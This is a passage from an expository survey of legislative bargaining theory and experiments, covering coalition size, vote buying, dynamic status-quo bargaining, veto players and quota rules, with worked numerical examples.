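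Practice didn't have the same effect as chat. When Agranov and Tergiman ran 30 games without chat, proposers still kept only 105 tokens on average in the second half. Baranski and Kagel (2015), in *Communication in legislative bargaining*, also found that chat makes proposers much stronger. Their groups of three divided $30 with no discounting, so the proposer's predicted share was $20. Proposers kept $14.60 without chat and between $17.60 and $19 with it.

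Under unanimity, members can't compete for a place in the coalition because the proposer needs every vote. They talked mostly in public, and 80% of late conversations included appeals to fairness, such as "Equal is nice." With chat, 94% of the first proposals that passed in the late games were exact five-way splits, compared with 13% without chat.

Without chat, groups bargaining under unanimity rule did worse with practice, as proposers learned to ask for more and the other members did not become more willing to accept it. In the first game, 44% of proposals were equal splits and 6% of proposals failed. By the last five games, 7.5% were equal splits, 44% failed, and the groups lost 15% of the surplus to delay.

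### Is it fairness?

Responders in two-person experiments also give up money rather than accept a bad deal. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Frechette and colleagues note that responders consistently refuse offers below 30–40% of the total.

The students in their own experiments held out for a decent share for themselves but cared much less about what others received. Coalition partners readily voted for proposals that gave two members nothing. In the second experiment, a voter's own share accounted for 92% of the variation that the statistical model of voting explained.

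Economists often model fairness as inequity aversion, which means that people lose utility when others have more than they do, and perhaps also when others have less. Montero (2007), in *Inequity aversion may increase inequity*, showed that inequity aversion can make the shares less equal.

Suppose three parties bargain under majority rule with δ close to 1, and each party's utility is its own share minus half the total amount by which the other parties' shares exceed it. The proposer offers one partner s, keeps 1 − s, and gives the third party nothing.

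1. The proposer is ahead of both others, so its utility is 1 − s.
2. The partner is behind the proposer by 1 − 2s, so its utility is s − (1 − 2s)/2, or 2s − 1/2.
3. The third party is behind the other two by a total of 1, so its utility is −1/2.
4. Before a draw, each party expects the average of these three utilities, which is s/3. A partner accepts if 2s − 1/2 is at least s/3, so the smallest acceptable offer is s = 0.3.

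Without envy, the partner would require 0.333 and the proposer would keep 0.667. Envy makes exclusion more painful, so the partner accepts less to avoid the risk of being excluded, and the proposer keeps 0.7.

When parties are less patient, envy can raise the amount a partner must be offered, as expected, but only slightly. In a group of five dividing $25 with δ = 0.8, envy of the same strength would raise that amount from $4 to $4.14, and even extreme envy would raise it only to about $4.40. The second-highest amount in accepted closed-rule proposals averaged $6.62, so envy explains little of the gap.

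### Is it fear of retaliation?

Baranski and Morton suggest that proposers may ask for less because they expect retaliation if their proposal fails. The effect depends on how likely failure is, because a proposer who is sure the proposal will pass has no reason to fear retaliation.

The numbers from Frechette and colleagues allow a rough test of the retaliation explanation. Suppose retaliation were so severe that a failed proposer always ended up with nothing. Proposing $15, $5 and $5 would still earn an average of 0.87 × $15, or $13.05, which is more than the $10.37 that proposers typically asked for. Retaliation can't be the whole explanation unless proposers were also very averse to risk or greatly overestimated the chance of rejection. Overestimation fits the effect of chat, through which proposers learn what others will accept.

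### Is the game too hard to work out?

Agranov and colleagues tested whether people exploit weak partners less when that weakness is harder to see. Groups of three divided a prize by majority rule, without discounting, in games of one, two or three rounds. If every proposal failed, the players received default payments that they knew in advance.

In the one-round game, the defaults were 5% of the prize for the proposer, 5% for one of the others and 90% for the third. The weak partner is the other player with a 5% default, so the proposer should be able to keep 95%.

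In the two-round game, a different player proposed in each round, and everyone knew the order. Both proposers had defaults of 5%, and the third player had a default of 90%. The third player is in a weak position despite the high default, because in round two the second proposer would give the first proposer 5% in exchange for a vote and give the third player nothing. In round one, the first proposer can therefore win the third player's vote by offering nothing, and keep the whole prize.

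The three-round game had defaults of zero, and the players learned who would propose next before voting on the current proposal. The first proposer should again get everything, by Ali and colleagues' argument about predictable proposers. The experimenters could compare the full game with versions in which they had already done one or two steps of the reasoning for the players, at least approximately.

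The students came from the University of California, Irvine (UCI), and from Caltech, where students score higher on mathematics tests. The table shows first-round offers after the students had gained some experience. The three-round columns cover games in which a different player was due to propose next.

| | Caltech, 1 round | Caltech, 2 rounds | Caltech, 3 rounds | UCI, 1 round | UCI, 2 rounds | UCI, 3 rounds |
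|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers to only one partner | 86% | 86% | 77% | 68% | 74% | 52% |
| Of these, offers to the stronger player | 0% | 12% | 25% | 1% | 66% | 46% |
| Proposer's share in offers to the weaker player alone | 77% | 69% | just over 50% | 70% | 56% | 52% |
| Offers that split equally among those included | 15% | 25% | 60% | 14% | 51% | 83% |
| Most profitable share to ask for, given how people voted | 76% | 69% | 53% | 73% | 59% | 51% |

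In the one-round game, proposers at both universities nearly always chose the weak partner and took most of the prize, and inequality had no detectable effect on votes. A fixed taste for equality would have affected votes in this game too. In the three-round game, UCI students chose between strong and weak partners almost at random, and voters at both universities became more likely to reject unequal proposals. Equal splits were then close to the best a selfish proposer could do.

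The three-round games at UCI also tested whether announcing the next proposer in advance gives the current proposer more power. The predicted share for the first proposer is 67% without advance notice and 100% with it. The observed share was between 41% and 44% in both cases.

Agranov and colleagues explain why a confused proposer might offer half. In their account, the proposer thinks that a partner's lowest acceptable offer is equally likely to be anything from zero up to some limit of at least one half. The chance that an offer of s succeeds is then proportional to s. A proposer who expects to receive d after a rejection gains an extra 1 − s − d when the offer succeeds. The expected gain is therefore proportional to s(1 − s − d), which is largest at s = (1 − d)/2. A proposer who expects nothing after a rejection offers one partner half, and one who expects 20% keeps 60% and offers 40%.

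This fits the chat results well, since messages about prices remove much of the uncertainty. The evidence for complexity itself is less clear, because the one-round game differs from the three-round game both in how much reasoning it takes and in how visible the players' strengths are. Unequal default payments in the one-round game might make an unequal division seem more legitimate, whereas everyone's default in the three-round game is zero.

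In another experiment in Agranov's survey, Frechette and Vespa varied the discount factor and found that about 90% of votes matched the equilibrium rule of accepting anything worth at least the continuation value. Voters may therefore respond to bargaining strength more than they would if they simply held out for an equal share. Breitmoser and Tan, also covered in the survey, compared the full game with a one-round version that paid the continuation values after a rejection. Selfish players should behave the same way in both, but behaviour differed substantially. Breitmoser and Tan favour the explanation that people become more generous once their own payoff passes a reference point, so fairness may still matter in a form that standard inequity aversion does not capture.

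### Letting anyone propose at any time

All these experiments give one person at a time the exclusive right to propose. Tremewan and Vanberg (2018), in *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*, removed that right. Three players saw a triangle of possible divisions on a screen, and each could click on any point at any time. The surplus shrank by 10% every ten seconds. A game ended when two players under majority rule, or all three under unanimity, had stayed on the same point for five seconds.

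Much of the usual pattern still held. Under majority rule, 72% of agreements left one player with nothing, rising to 83% in the second half of the session. Agreement took longer than ten seconds in 25% of majority games and 46% of unanimity games. Delay cost 4% of the surplus under majority rule and 15% under unanimity.

The proposer's advantage disappeared. Half of all majority agreements were even splits between two players. When the shares were unequal, the player who first clicked on the winning division usually got less than a partner. In an earlier experiment by Miller and Vanberg with a random proposer and δ = 0.9, the most common majority agreement was 60:40 in the proposer's favour.

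Tremewan and Vanberg suggest that the excluded player causes this reversal. Once two players have settled on an even split, the third can break it up only by offering one of them more than half. The excluded player then proposes the final deal but gets the smaller share. Being quick still helped under majority rule, where the first player to click on any division earned 36% of the surplus on average, while the others earned 30%.

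## Why winning coalitions are sometimes minimal and sometimes include everyone

With practice, most laboratory groups under majority rule leave out at least some of the members whose votes the proposer doesn't need. But legislatures that hand out public money often pass bills with nearly everyone's support, even when a bare majority would be enough.

### The size principle

The political scientist William Riker made the classic case for small coalitions in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). His size principle, as Damiani (2026) quotes it in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, holds that "only minimum winning coalitions occur" under certain conditions. The game must be zero-sum, so that the winners gain exactly what the losers lose, and the players must be rational, have perfect information, and be able to compensate one another for support.

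Suppose five people each put $1 at stake, and any majority can take the losers' stakes. A coalition of three wins $2, or 67 cents each. If it admits a fourth member, it wins only $1, or 25 cents each, and a coalition of all five wins nothing. Each member beyond the third takes a share of the winnings and also reduces the total by $1, because there is one fewer loser to pay.

Riker made a weaker claim about real politics, that people build coalitions as large as they believe they need. An organizer who is unsure of some votes may therefore recruit a few extra ones. Damiani notes that Riker offered only fragments of evidence, mostly from American political history. The zero-sum condition is the most doubtful of the four because a legislature's choices can change the total payoff as well as how it is divided.

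### When every district wants a project

In *A rational choice perspective on congressional norms*, Weingast (1979) dropped that condition to explain why researchers studying congressional spending kept finding unanimous coalitions. In his model, each legislator has one local project that is worth b to their own district and costs c, which all districts share equally. Legislators can't pay each other, so they form a majority by putting several projects into one package.

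Universalism means funding every legislator's project. The alternative is a minimum winning coalition, and a legislator doesn't know in advance who will be in it. The table compares the two for a legislature with five districts.

| Net gain per district | Benefit 3, cost 2 | Benefit 2, cost 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All five projects funded | 1 | −1 |
| Three funded: a district with a project | 1.8 | 0.2 |
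| Three funded: a district without one | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| Three funded: average before the coalition forms | 0.6 | −0.6 |

In the first column, three projects cost 6, so each district pays 1.2. A legislator has a 60% chance of being in the coalition and gaining 1.8, and a 40% chance of being left out and losing 1.2, for an expected gain of 0.6 × 1.8 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.6. Under universalism, every legislator is certain to gain 1. With n districts, the expected gain from a minimum winning coalition is (b − c)(n + 1)/2n, which falls towards half the gain from universalism as n grows.

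The gain comes from building two more worthwhile projects. If the legislators were instead dividing a fixed dollar, including everyone would not raise the average.

When projects cost more than they are worth, universalism becomes the most harmful outcome because it builds the most projects. A majority would still pass a package of three, since its members gain 0.2 each at the others' expense. *Weingast, B. (1979), A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms* (2016), a set of class notes on the article, describes the universalism game as one that requires unanimous consent. That requirement would protect the legislators here, because all five would reject a package that would leave each of them 1 worse off. A custom of letting every member add a project unchallenged would not protect them, because adding one brings a district 2 and costs it only 0.6, so all five would do it.

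#### What would enforce the norm

Legislators prefer universalism before they know who will be in the majority. Once three of the five have formed a majority, they can drop the other two projects and get 1.8 each instead of 1. The two excluded legislators can't lure any of the three away, because each of the three already has a project and can't accept money. When people divide a dollar, by contrast, an outsider can always offer an insider more. Weingast shows that this legislative game therefore has a core, made up of the minimum winning coalitions.

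Legislators may keep to the norm because they will bargain over future budgets. Suppose the legislature passes a budget every year, and if a majority ever breaks the norm, everyone expects random minimum winning coalitions from then on. A member of that majority gains 0.8 this year but loses 0.4 on average in every later year. The norm survives if δ, here the weight on next year's budget relative to this year's, is at least 2/3. For any b greater than c, the threshold is c/b, whatever the number of districts, so legislators must be very patient to sustain the norm when projects are barely worth their cost.

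The threat also depends on majorities being temporary. If the same three legislators expected to stay together, they would get 1.8 every year and would not need the norm. Weingast interprets universalism as a choice of rules, but a written rule doesn't remove the problem if a majority can rewrite it.

### Buying votes when a rival can respond

*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) explains large coalitions without assuming a norm or worthwhile projects. In its model, one lobby wants a bill to pass and makes offers to legislators. A rival lobby that wants to block the bill sees those offers and then makes its own.

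Take three legislators who don't care about the bill, and a rival who would pay up to $12 to stop it. If the first lobby buys two votes, the rival needs to win back only one. Each of the two must therefore get $12, for a total of $24. If the first lobby buys all three, the rival must win back two. Offers of $6 each make that cost $12, so the first lobby spends only $18. (The rival doesn't bother when blocking the bill would cost everything it stands to gain.)

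The saving from buying everyone grows rapidly with the size of the legislature. Buying a bare majority of n legislators costs $12 × (n + 1)/2, because each member must be paid the full $12. Buying everyone costs $12 × 2n/(n + 1), which never reaches $24. With 101 legislators, a bare majority costs $612 and the whole legislature costs about $23.76.

Large coalitions lose this advantage if each additional legislator strongly dislikes the bill, since the lobby has to overcome that dislike before the vote is of any use. Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, give predictions for seven identical legislators when offers must be whole numbers of points:

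| Most the rival would pay | Each legislator's dislike of the bill | Cheapest secure coalition | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 7 | 25 |
| 12 | 19.5 | 4 | 128 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 7 | 109 |
| 60 | 19.5 | 6 | 238 |

A lobby may have to pay even its natural supporters. In another of their examples, three legislators favour the lobby's bill by 12.5 points and four oppose it by 19.5. If a rival is willing to pay 12, the lobby can buy one opponent for 32 and pay its supporters nothing. If the rival is willing to pay 60, the lobby's cheapest option is to pay its three supporters 8 each and buy three opponents, for a total of 142.

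Fehrler and Schneider tested the model on 82 students, who played the lobbies while a computer cast the legislators' votes. The students often bribed more than a bare majority when the model predicted it. The most common number of bribes matched the prediction in every case in the table except the last, where winning was most expensive, but the average number differed significantly from the prediction in all four cases.

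The size of the winning coalition depends heavily on the order in which the lobbies move. Fehrler and Schneider solved a game with three legislators and a rival lobby willing to pay up to 2. When the rival moves second, the first lobby pays all three legislators a total of 5. When both move at once, the lobby that would have moved first makes offers to all three only a quarter of the time, offers 2.25 on average, and still wins at least 96% of the time. Grossman and Helpman had objected to the assumption of sequential moves because nothing stops two lobbies from approaching legislators at the same time. Groseclose and Snyder defend it on the grounds that supporters of the status quo can wait to see a bill before reacting, and that a coalition may have to survive repeated attacks over several sessions. Their defence seems reasonable for a long legislative fight, but less so for a single quick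 vote.

Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, also found that one of the original results was wrong, because a condition Groseclose and Snyder had thought necessary for bare majorities is not necessary. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted the correction and showed that their result holds if the winning lobby leaves at least one coalition member unpaid. The correction doesn't affect the basic reason for buying extra votes.

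### When today's agreement is tomorrow's default

In the Baron–Ferejohn model, agreement ends the game, but many laws stay in force until a majority replaces them. *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining* (Eraslan, Evdokimov and Zápal, 2022) surveys models with an endogenous status quo, in which the parties bargain again each period and the outcome if they fail to agree depends on their earlier decisions.

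*A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game* (Kalandrakis 2004) models three parties that divide a new dollar each period by majority rule. A randomly chosen party proposes a division, and if the proposal fails, last period's division applies again. Strategies may depend on this default but not on the rest of the history. In the equilibrium Kalandrakis found, the parties eventually reach a point after which each period's proposer takes the whole dollar.

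Suppose A took everything last period and B is now drawn to propose. If B's proposal fails, C will get nothing, so C has no reason to vote against giving B everything. The next proposer can do the same.

More equal divisions don't last either. Suppose the default gives A 0.6, B 0.4 and C nothing, with δ = 0.8. If A or B is the proposer, that party asks for the whole dollar, and C votes yes because it gains from the change. Once one party has everything, C can take the whole dollar when its own turn to propose comes, whereas under the old default it would have to pay A or B for a vote. According to the formulas in an earlier version, Kalandrakis (2001), *On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games*, C's expected income from the next period onwards is worth 1.67 if one party takes everything now and 1.52 if the default survives. From any starting point, the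 parties reach the stage where proposers take everything within 2.5 periods on average.

*Majority Rule Dynamics with Endogenous Status Quo* (Kalandrakis 2007) shows that with five or more parties this takes at most two periods. Suppose the first division among five parties leaves two with nothing. If one of those two proposes next, the other will vote yes without receiving a share, so the proposer needs to give a share to only one more party. At least three parties then have nothing, so every later proposer can get two votes from them without giving up a share, and can keep everything. In the one-shot model, by contrast, a patient proposer in a group of five keeps 60%.

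#### How compromise can survive

Kalandrakis's equilibrium, in which each party rotates between getting nothing and getting everything, can break down when extra money is worth much less to a party that already has a lot. Parties then do badly under the rotation, and fear of it can sustain a compromise.

Suppose five parties each get utility √x from a share of x. A permanent equal split gives each party 0.447 per period, while a rotation in which each proposer takes everything gives an average of 0.2. For simplicity, assume that any departure from the equal split leads to this rotation from the next period on.

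- At δ = 0.6, a party would need at least 0.67 of the dollar now to join a departure. The proposer needs two such partners and can't afford them, so the compromise holds.
- At δ = 0.2, two partners would each accept 0.26. The proposer could keep 0.48, and the compromise would break.
- At δ = 0.8, the threat is empty. A proposer who could take everything would do better by restoring the equal split.

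In this example compromise works for δ between about 0.34 and 0.69. With 101 parties the range is about 0.31 to 0.91.

Bowen and Zahran find the same pattern in a full model in *On Dynamic Compromise* (2012). Compromise survives only if unequal divisions can lead to a spiral that ends it completely, and the range of discount factors that support it widens as the legislature grows. In a 2009 version, they state that discounting must be neither too small nor too large.

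Parties that don't mind risk can sustain a compromise too, if they are patient enough. Return to three parties whose utility equals their share, and suppose everyone expects the following:

1. If the default gives two parties 0.4 each and the third 0.2, it stays in place.
2. After any other division, the next proposer restores one of this kind, with 0.4 for itself and for the party on its left. Each party then has a one-in-three chance of being the one that gets 0.2, so it expects 0.333 per period.
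3. A party that now has 0.4 could get at most 1 by helping to pass some other division, and would expect 0.333 per period afterwards. If δ is above 0.9, that is worth less than 0.4 every period, so the party refuses.

The party with 0.2 can't find a partner to support a change. It could propose swapping shares with one of the others, but the third party would still get 0.4, so it is indifferent and can vote no. Everyone therefore gets something in every period.

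When δ is above about 0.913, the same expectations can support shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which waste 30% of every dollar. Anesi and Seidmann (2015), in *Bargaining in standing committees with an endogenous default*, prove that when agreement doesn't require unanimity, sufficiently patient parties may waste a substantial part of the surplus each period, and that the size principle fails in some equilibria.

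Kalandrakis's equilibrium also exists in this three-party game, at the same discount factors. The rules and the parties' preferences are identical, so the difference comes from what the parties expect to happen after a departure from the current division. Anesi and Duggan (2016) show that when players are patient, there is a continuum of equilibria even if strategies can depend only on the default. Without evidence about the parties' expectations, the theory can't determine how large a patient legislature's coalitions will be.

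### What lopsided votes can show

Large majorities are common in the US House of Representatives. This is evidence against the size principle as a general law of legislatures, but much weaker evidence for universalism, because a yes vote doesn't show whether the member's district received anything.

In Kalandrakis's equilibrium, if one of five parties took everything last period and another proposes to take everything now, the three parties that get nothing either way vote yes. The most unequal division possible therefore passes by four votes to one. In the vote-buying model, legislators who already like a bill may support it without being paid. A lobby that pays everyone may be protecting the bill from a rival rather than following a norm of sharing.

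Spending records measure universalism more directly, but totals over many bills can also mislead. Suppose a legislature with five districts passes five bills, each funding three districts chosen at random. A given district has about a 1% chance (0.4⁵) of getting nothing from any of them, so almost every district would receive money even though every coalition was minimal. To distinguish universalism from a series of narrow bargains, researchers need to know which districts each bill funded and how much each received.

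## Veto players and supermajority rules

Voting rules can also enlarge coalitions directly, by requiring more votes or by giving certain parties a veto. The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states vote on EU laws, uses several quotas. Most laws that the European Commission proposes need yes votes from 55% of the states (15) with at least 65% of the EU's population. When the proposal doesn't come from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief, the Council needs 72% of the states (20). Taxation and most foreign policy decisions require unanimity.

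The table shows what the Baron–Ferejohn model predicts if 27 equal and very patient states divide a budget under these quotas, leaving population aside.

| Quota | Proposer's share | Each partner's share | States that get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.481 | 0.037 | 12 |
| 20 | 0.296 | 0.037 | 7 |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0 |

Each additional vote required makes the proposer give part of its share to one more state. When the states are equal, a higher quota therefore makes the final shares more even, but each state's expected share before the proposer is drawn is still 1/27.

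The population requirement makes large states harder to leave out. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half of the EU's population, so under this requirement alone they could block any proposal together. The rules prevent this by requiring at least four states to block.

### Quotas when parties differ

If parties differ, the quota can change expected payoffs too. Evdokimov (2023), in *Equality in legislative bargaining*, studies a model in which each party has its own productivity and a coalition's surplus is the sum of its members' productivities. Raising the quota makes expected payoffs more equal, as measured by the Gini coefficient. Parties that belong to every coalition expect the same payoff even if their productivities differ, so under unanimity all parties expect the same payoff. With any lower quota, expected payoffs become as unequal as productivities when parties are perfectly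 patient.

The effect can reverse if the surplus depends on who proposes. Suppose three parties have δ = 0.8, and the amount available is 1.1 when A proposes, 1 when B does and 0.9 when C does. Under majority rule, proposers choose C as a partner more often than A, just enough that all three expect 0.333. Under unanimity, every proposer needs both of the others, so C loses this advantage, and A expects 0.5, B 0.333 and C 0.167. Eraslan and Merlo find that, as parties become more patient, more inclusive voting rules produce less equitable allocations.

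A supermajority rule also gives limited protection against a party that makes every proposal. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) considers a single agenda setter that can propose changes to the current default for a fixed number of rounds. If n voters are dividing money and the quota q is below unanimity, the setter gets its favourite policy from any starting point, as long as there are at least n/(n − q) rounds. In each round the setter can do without n − q votes, so it can take what those voters would have received. Three rounds are enough under a two-thirds quota, and ten are enough with 100 voters and a quota of 90.

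### One veto player

Suppose V, A and B divide a surplus of 1 by majority rule, each with an equal chance of proposing, but no proposal can pass without V's vote. Let v be V's expected payoff before a proposer is drawn, and let w be the expected payoff of each of A and B at that point.

1. If A proposes, it needs only V's vote. It offers V δv, keeps 1 − δv and gives B nothing. B does the same when it proposes.
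2. If V proposes, it needs either A or B. It picks one at random, offers δw and keeps 1 − δw.
3. A proposes one time in three, and one time in six it is V's chosen partner. Hence w = (1/3)(1 − δv) + (1/6)δw.
4. The first proposal passes, so v + 2w = 1. Substituting v = 1 − 2w gives w = 2(1 − δ)/(6 − 5δ) and v = (2 − δ)/(6 − 5δ).

| | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V's expected payoff | 0.429 | 0.733 | 0.840 |
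| Expected payoff of A and of B | 0.286 | 0.133 | 0.080 |
| V's share when V proposes | 0.857 | 0.880 | 0.924 |
| A's share when A proposes | 0.786 | 0.340 | 0.202 |

As δ approaches 1, V's share approaches 100%. V faces no competition, but A and B compete for the second seat in the coalition, and if one of them refuses V's offer, V may turn to the other in the next round. The game has the same characteristic function as the market with one buyer and two sellers, where patient bargaining also leads to the core outcome, in which the buyer pays nothing.

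Winter (1994), in *Voting And Vetoing*, showed that parties without a veto earn nothing in equilibrium, and examined two ways of limiting a veto player's power. (As Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, summarizes the 1996 version, their share falls to zero as the cost of delay becomes negligible.)

Winter's first remedy is a deadline. If the three parties above have only two rounds to agree and δ = 0.9, V's expected share is 0.433 instead of 0.733, because V would have to accept even an offer of zero in the last round.

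The second remedy is to add members without a veto. The same algebra for n parties shows that V expects (1 − δf)/(1 − δ) times as much as any other party, where f is the fraction of the other parties whose votes V needs. Under simple majority rule with an odd number of parties, f is one half, so at δ = 0.9 V expects 5.5 times as much as any other party, whatever the size of the group. In a group of 101, that is only 5% of the surplus. V can credibly refuse an offer only if its own turn to propose is worth waiting for, and in a large group that turn rarely comes. In the group of 101, δ would have to be about 0.999 for V to expect more than 80% of the surplus.

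### A veto without the right to propose

If V can never propose, every offer it receives is δv, where v is its expected payoff, so v = δv and V's expected payoff is zero. If V proposes with probability 10%, and A and B with 45% each, V's expected payoff at δ = 0.9 rises to 0.379. If each refusal risks a collapse that would leave V with a fallback payoff, a veto without proposal rights is worth exactly that fallback, so it protects V from losses but gives it no share of the gains from agreement.

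EU governments are in a similar formal position on taxation, where the Commission proposes and every government has a veto, though they can bargain informally over the draft.

adambrown.info's *McCarty*, a set of notes on an article by the political scientist Nolan McCarty (2000), summarizes a related argument. The value of a veto or a proposal right depends on what rights everyone else has, because proposers work around the most expensive partners. They can do this even to the US president, since two thirds of both houses of Congress can override a presidential veto. The notes add that a veto's value depends on how far ahead the bargainers look, which may in turn depend on term lengths and term limits.

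### Veto players in the laboratory

*Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010) compares three-person groups with and without a veto player, at different costs of delay. *Dissertation abstract* (Sung, 2007) describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which a failed vote shrank the pot by either 5% or 50%.

According to *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, veto players who proposed got significantly more than other proposers, both in their own groups and in groups without a veto player, but less than the theory predicts. Groups with a veto player also took longer to agree, especially when delay reduced payoffs only slightly, mainly because proposals from the other two players often failed. In an extra treatment that separated veto power from proposal power, veto power mattered more.

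The survey also reports that players without a veto accepted lower shares when delay was more costly, and describes this as consistent with the theory, but the equilibrium above implies the opposite. The least such a player should accept from V is δw, which is 14% of the pot when a failed vote costs half of it and 8% when it costs 5%, because V is stronger when delay costs less. The players may have focused more on the immediate loss of money than on their position in the next round.

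### When a good fallback hurts

A party that would do well without an agreement is hard to satisfy, but it can block an agreement only if its vote is necessary. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, study a version of the Baron–Ferejohn model in which talks can collapse. After a failed proposal, talks continue with probability δ and otherwise end, leaving each party i with a fallback payoff r_i.

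Under unanimity, if the fallbacks add up to no more than 1, each party expects its own fallback plus an equal share of the gain from agreement:

r_i + (1 − the sum of all fallbacks)/n.

In one example, the fallbacks are 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for C, and talks continue two thirds of the time. Under unanimity, C expects 0.667 and the others 0.167 each. Under majority rule, C requires 0.333 for its vote, while A and B require only 0.25 each, so A and B seek each other's votes and C gets a share only when it proposes. C then expects 0.25 and the others 0.375 each. More generally, if the quota is below unanimity and agreement is immediate, the party with the best fallback never has the highest expected payoff.

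Majority rule can produce agreements that are worth less in total than no agreement. Suppose each of the three parties has a fallback of 0.4, so together they would get 1.2 if talks collapsed but only 1 from an agreement. A party that refuses an offer has a two-thirds chance of another round, worth 0.333 on average, and a one-third chance that talks collapse and it gets 0.4. Refusing is therefore worth 0.356 on average. The party accepts that amount, although its fallback is higher, because it can't force a collapse and might be left out next time. The proposer keeps 0.644. Under unanimity, the parties would refuse to agree and wait for talks to collapse.

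Miller and colleagues tested the model with 240 students in Bilbao, who divided 100 tokens in groups of three. The table shows average payoffs in tokens for the two sets of unequal fallbacks, listed in the same order as the fallbacks.

| Fallbacks | Unanimity: predicted | Unanimity: observed | Majority: predicted | Majority: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40 | 13, 33, 53 | 12.5, 27.0, 44.2 | 43, 34, 24 | 32.5, 32.4, 30.4 |
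| 0, 0, 60 | 13, 13, 73 | 12.3, 12.3, 58.7 | 38, 38, 25 | 33.1, 33.1, 28.5 |

Under unanimity, a better fallback clearly helped, though the player whose fallback was 60 tokens received slightly less on average than if bargaining had collapsed immediately. The others offered this player only 51 tokens on average.

Under majority rule, when the other two players had different fallbacks and the proposer included only one of them, it chose the one with the lower fallback 85% of the time. But the loss for the player with the best fallback was much smaller than predicted, and statistically significant only when that fallback was 60. About a third of proposals gave something to everyone, which reduced the loss. A fifth of first proposals also failed, and if bargaining then collapsed, that player received the most.

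### Veto power over many periods

When each agreement becomes the default for the next period, a veto also protects everything its holder has gained so far. In Nunnari's model, three parties, one with a veto, divide a new dollar each period. In the equilibrium Nunnari constructs, the veto player's share never falls once one of the others has nothing, and it rises whenever the veto player proposes.

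Suppose δ = 0.75 and the current division gives V 0.4, A 0.6 and B nothing. If V proposes, it offers B 0.3, which is δ/(3 − 2δ) times A's current share, and takes 0.7. B demands a share even though it currently has none, because a larger share for V leaves less for B to take when B proposes. The next time V proposes, it gives A 0.15 and keeps 0.85. When A or B proposes, V's share stays the same and the proposer takes the rest.

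V's share therefore approaches the whole dollar, but more slowly if the parties are patient, since A and B then demand more in return for giving up future bargaining power. In the one-time game, patience helps the veto player instead. Reducing V's chance of proposing also slows the process, but V's share stays at its initial level only if V can never propose.

Nunnari ran the game with 96 students. The veto player's share rose over time, and it rose faster when the discount factor δ was 0.5 than when it was 0.75. When the veto player held at least two thirds of the money, they still did one round later in 97–98% of cases. Divisions that gave everyone at least a quarter survived to the next round 80% of the time when δ was 0.75 and 55% of the time when it was 0.5, although in equilibrium they would end immediately.

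One explanation is that the two players without a veto protect each other. Each could gain today by helping the veto player take the other's share, but would then face the veto player alone. Sethi and Verriest (2025), in *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining*, find that such cooperation can last if the two players are patient and start with large shares. In an earlier version, they show that this cooperation can arise only if the veto player's chance of proposing is above a threshold. A veto player may therefore gain by giving up some of its power to propose, which breaks up the cooperation.

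Sethi and Verriest say that their results fit the experimental data better than earlier models do, but mutual protection probably doesn't explain all of the data. Nunnari proves that when players are equally likely to propose and δ is below 0.6, such a division can't be permanent in any subgame perfect equilibrium. Yet in the experiments, more than half of these divisions survived each round at δ = 0.5. Some players may simply have liked equal shares.

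### Do more veto players make policy harder to change?

The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that adding veto players can make policy change harder but never easier. A veto player accepts only changes it likes at least as much as the current policy, so an additional veto player can shrink the set of changes that everyone accepts but cannot expand it. Suppose the current policy is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each veto player wants a policy as close as possible to its own ideal. Veto players with ideals of 7 and 9 would both accept anything from 5 to 9. Adding a third with an ideal of 8 would leave that range the same, but adding one with an ideal of 4 would rule out every change. The distance between veto players therefore matters as well as their number.

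Tsebelis found in a 1999 study of labour laws in Western Europe that governments whose parties were further apart ideologically passed fewer significant laws, which supports veto player theory. McGann and Latner (2013) dispute that parties in a coalition government are veto players, since a party that refuses to agree may be replaceable. They also found evidence against the theory's prediction that policy is inflexible in consensus democracies, which rely on broad agreement among parties.

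Payments can also overcome a veto. *Policy Experimentation in Committees* models a committee that chooses between a safe policy and a risky reform. Even a small amount of redistribution is enough for an equilibrium with the best possible experimentation when there are no veto players, but the committee must be able to redistribute more when there are.

Tsebelis compares each change with the current policy and leaves out the later changes it might lead to. In *Political Economy of Redistribution*, Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin show that adding veto players or raising the quota can make property less secure when parties look ahead. Suppose V has a veto and A and B hold equal amounts. Under majority rule, A and B may each refuse to help V take from the other, for fear of being next. If B also gets a veto, fewer coalitions can change the division, but B no longer needs A's protection and can join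 V in taking what A has.

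## Unanimity: why alternating offers no longer give one answer

When two patient people, each with a veto, take turns making offers, Rubinstein's model predicts immediate agreement on one division of the surplus. If a third party with a veto joins them and the three take turns in a fixed order, any division can be an equilibrium, even one that gives everything to one party.

### Shaked's example

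The economist Avner Shaked is usually credited with the example that shows this, but never published it. Osborne and Rubinstein (1990), in *Bargaining and markets*, report it, and Herrero gave a version in a 1985 doctoral thesis. A, B and C propose in turn, and a proposal needs the consent of the other two. Pick any division and call it the plan. The parties then behave as follows:

1. Each proposer offers the plan, and the other two accept.
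2. If a proposer offers anything else, the plan changes before the others reply. The responder with the smaller offer is now due the whole surplus. (If the offers are equal, it is the one earlier in the order.)
3. That responder refuses, and in the next round the proposer, whoever it is, offers that party everything.
4. If a party refuses a planned offer, the plan stays the same and the next proposer repeats it.

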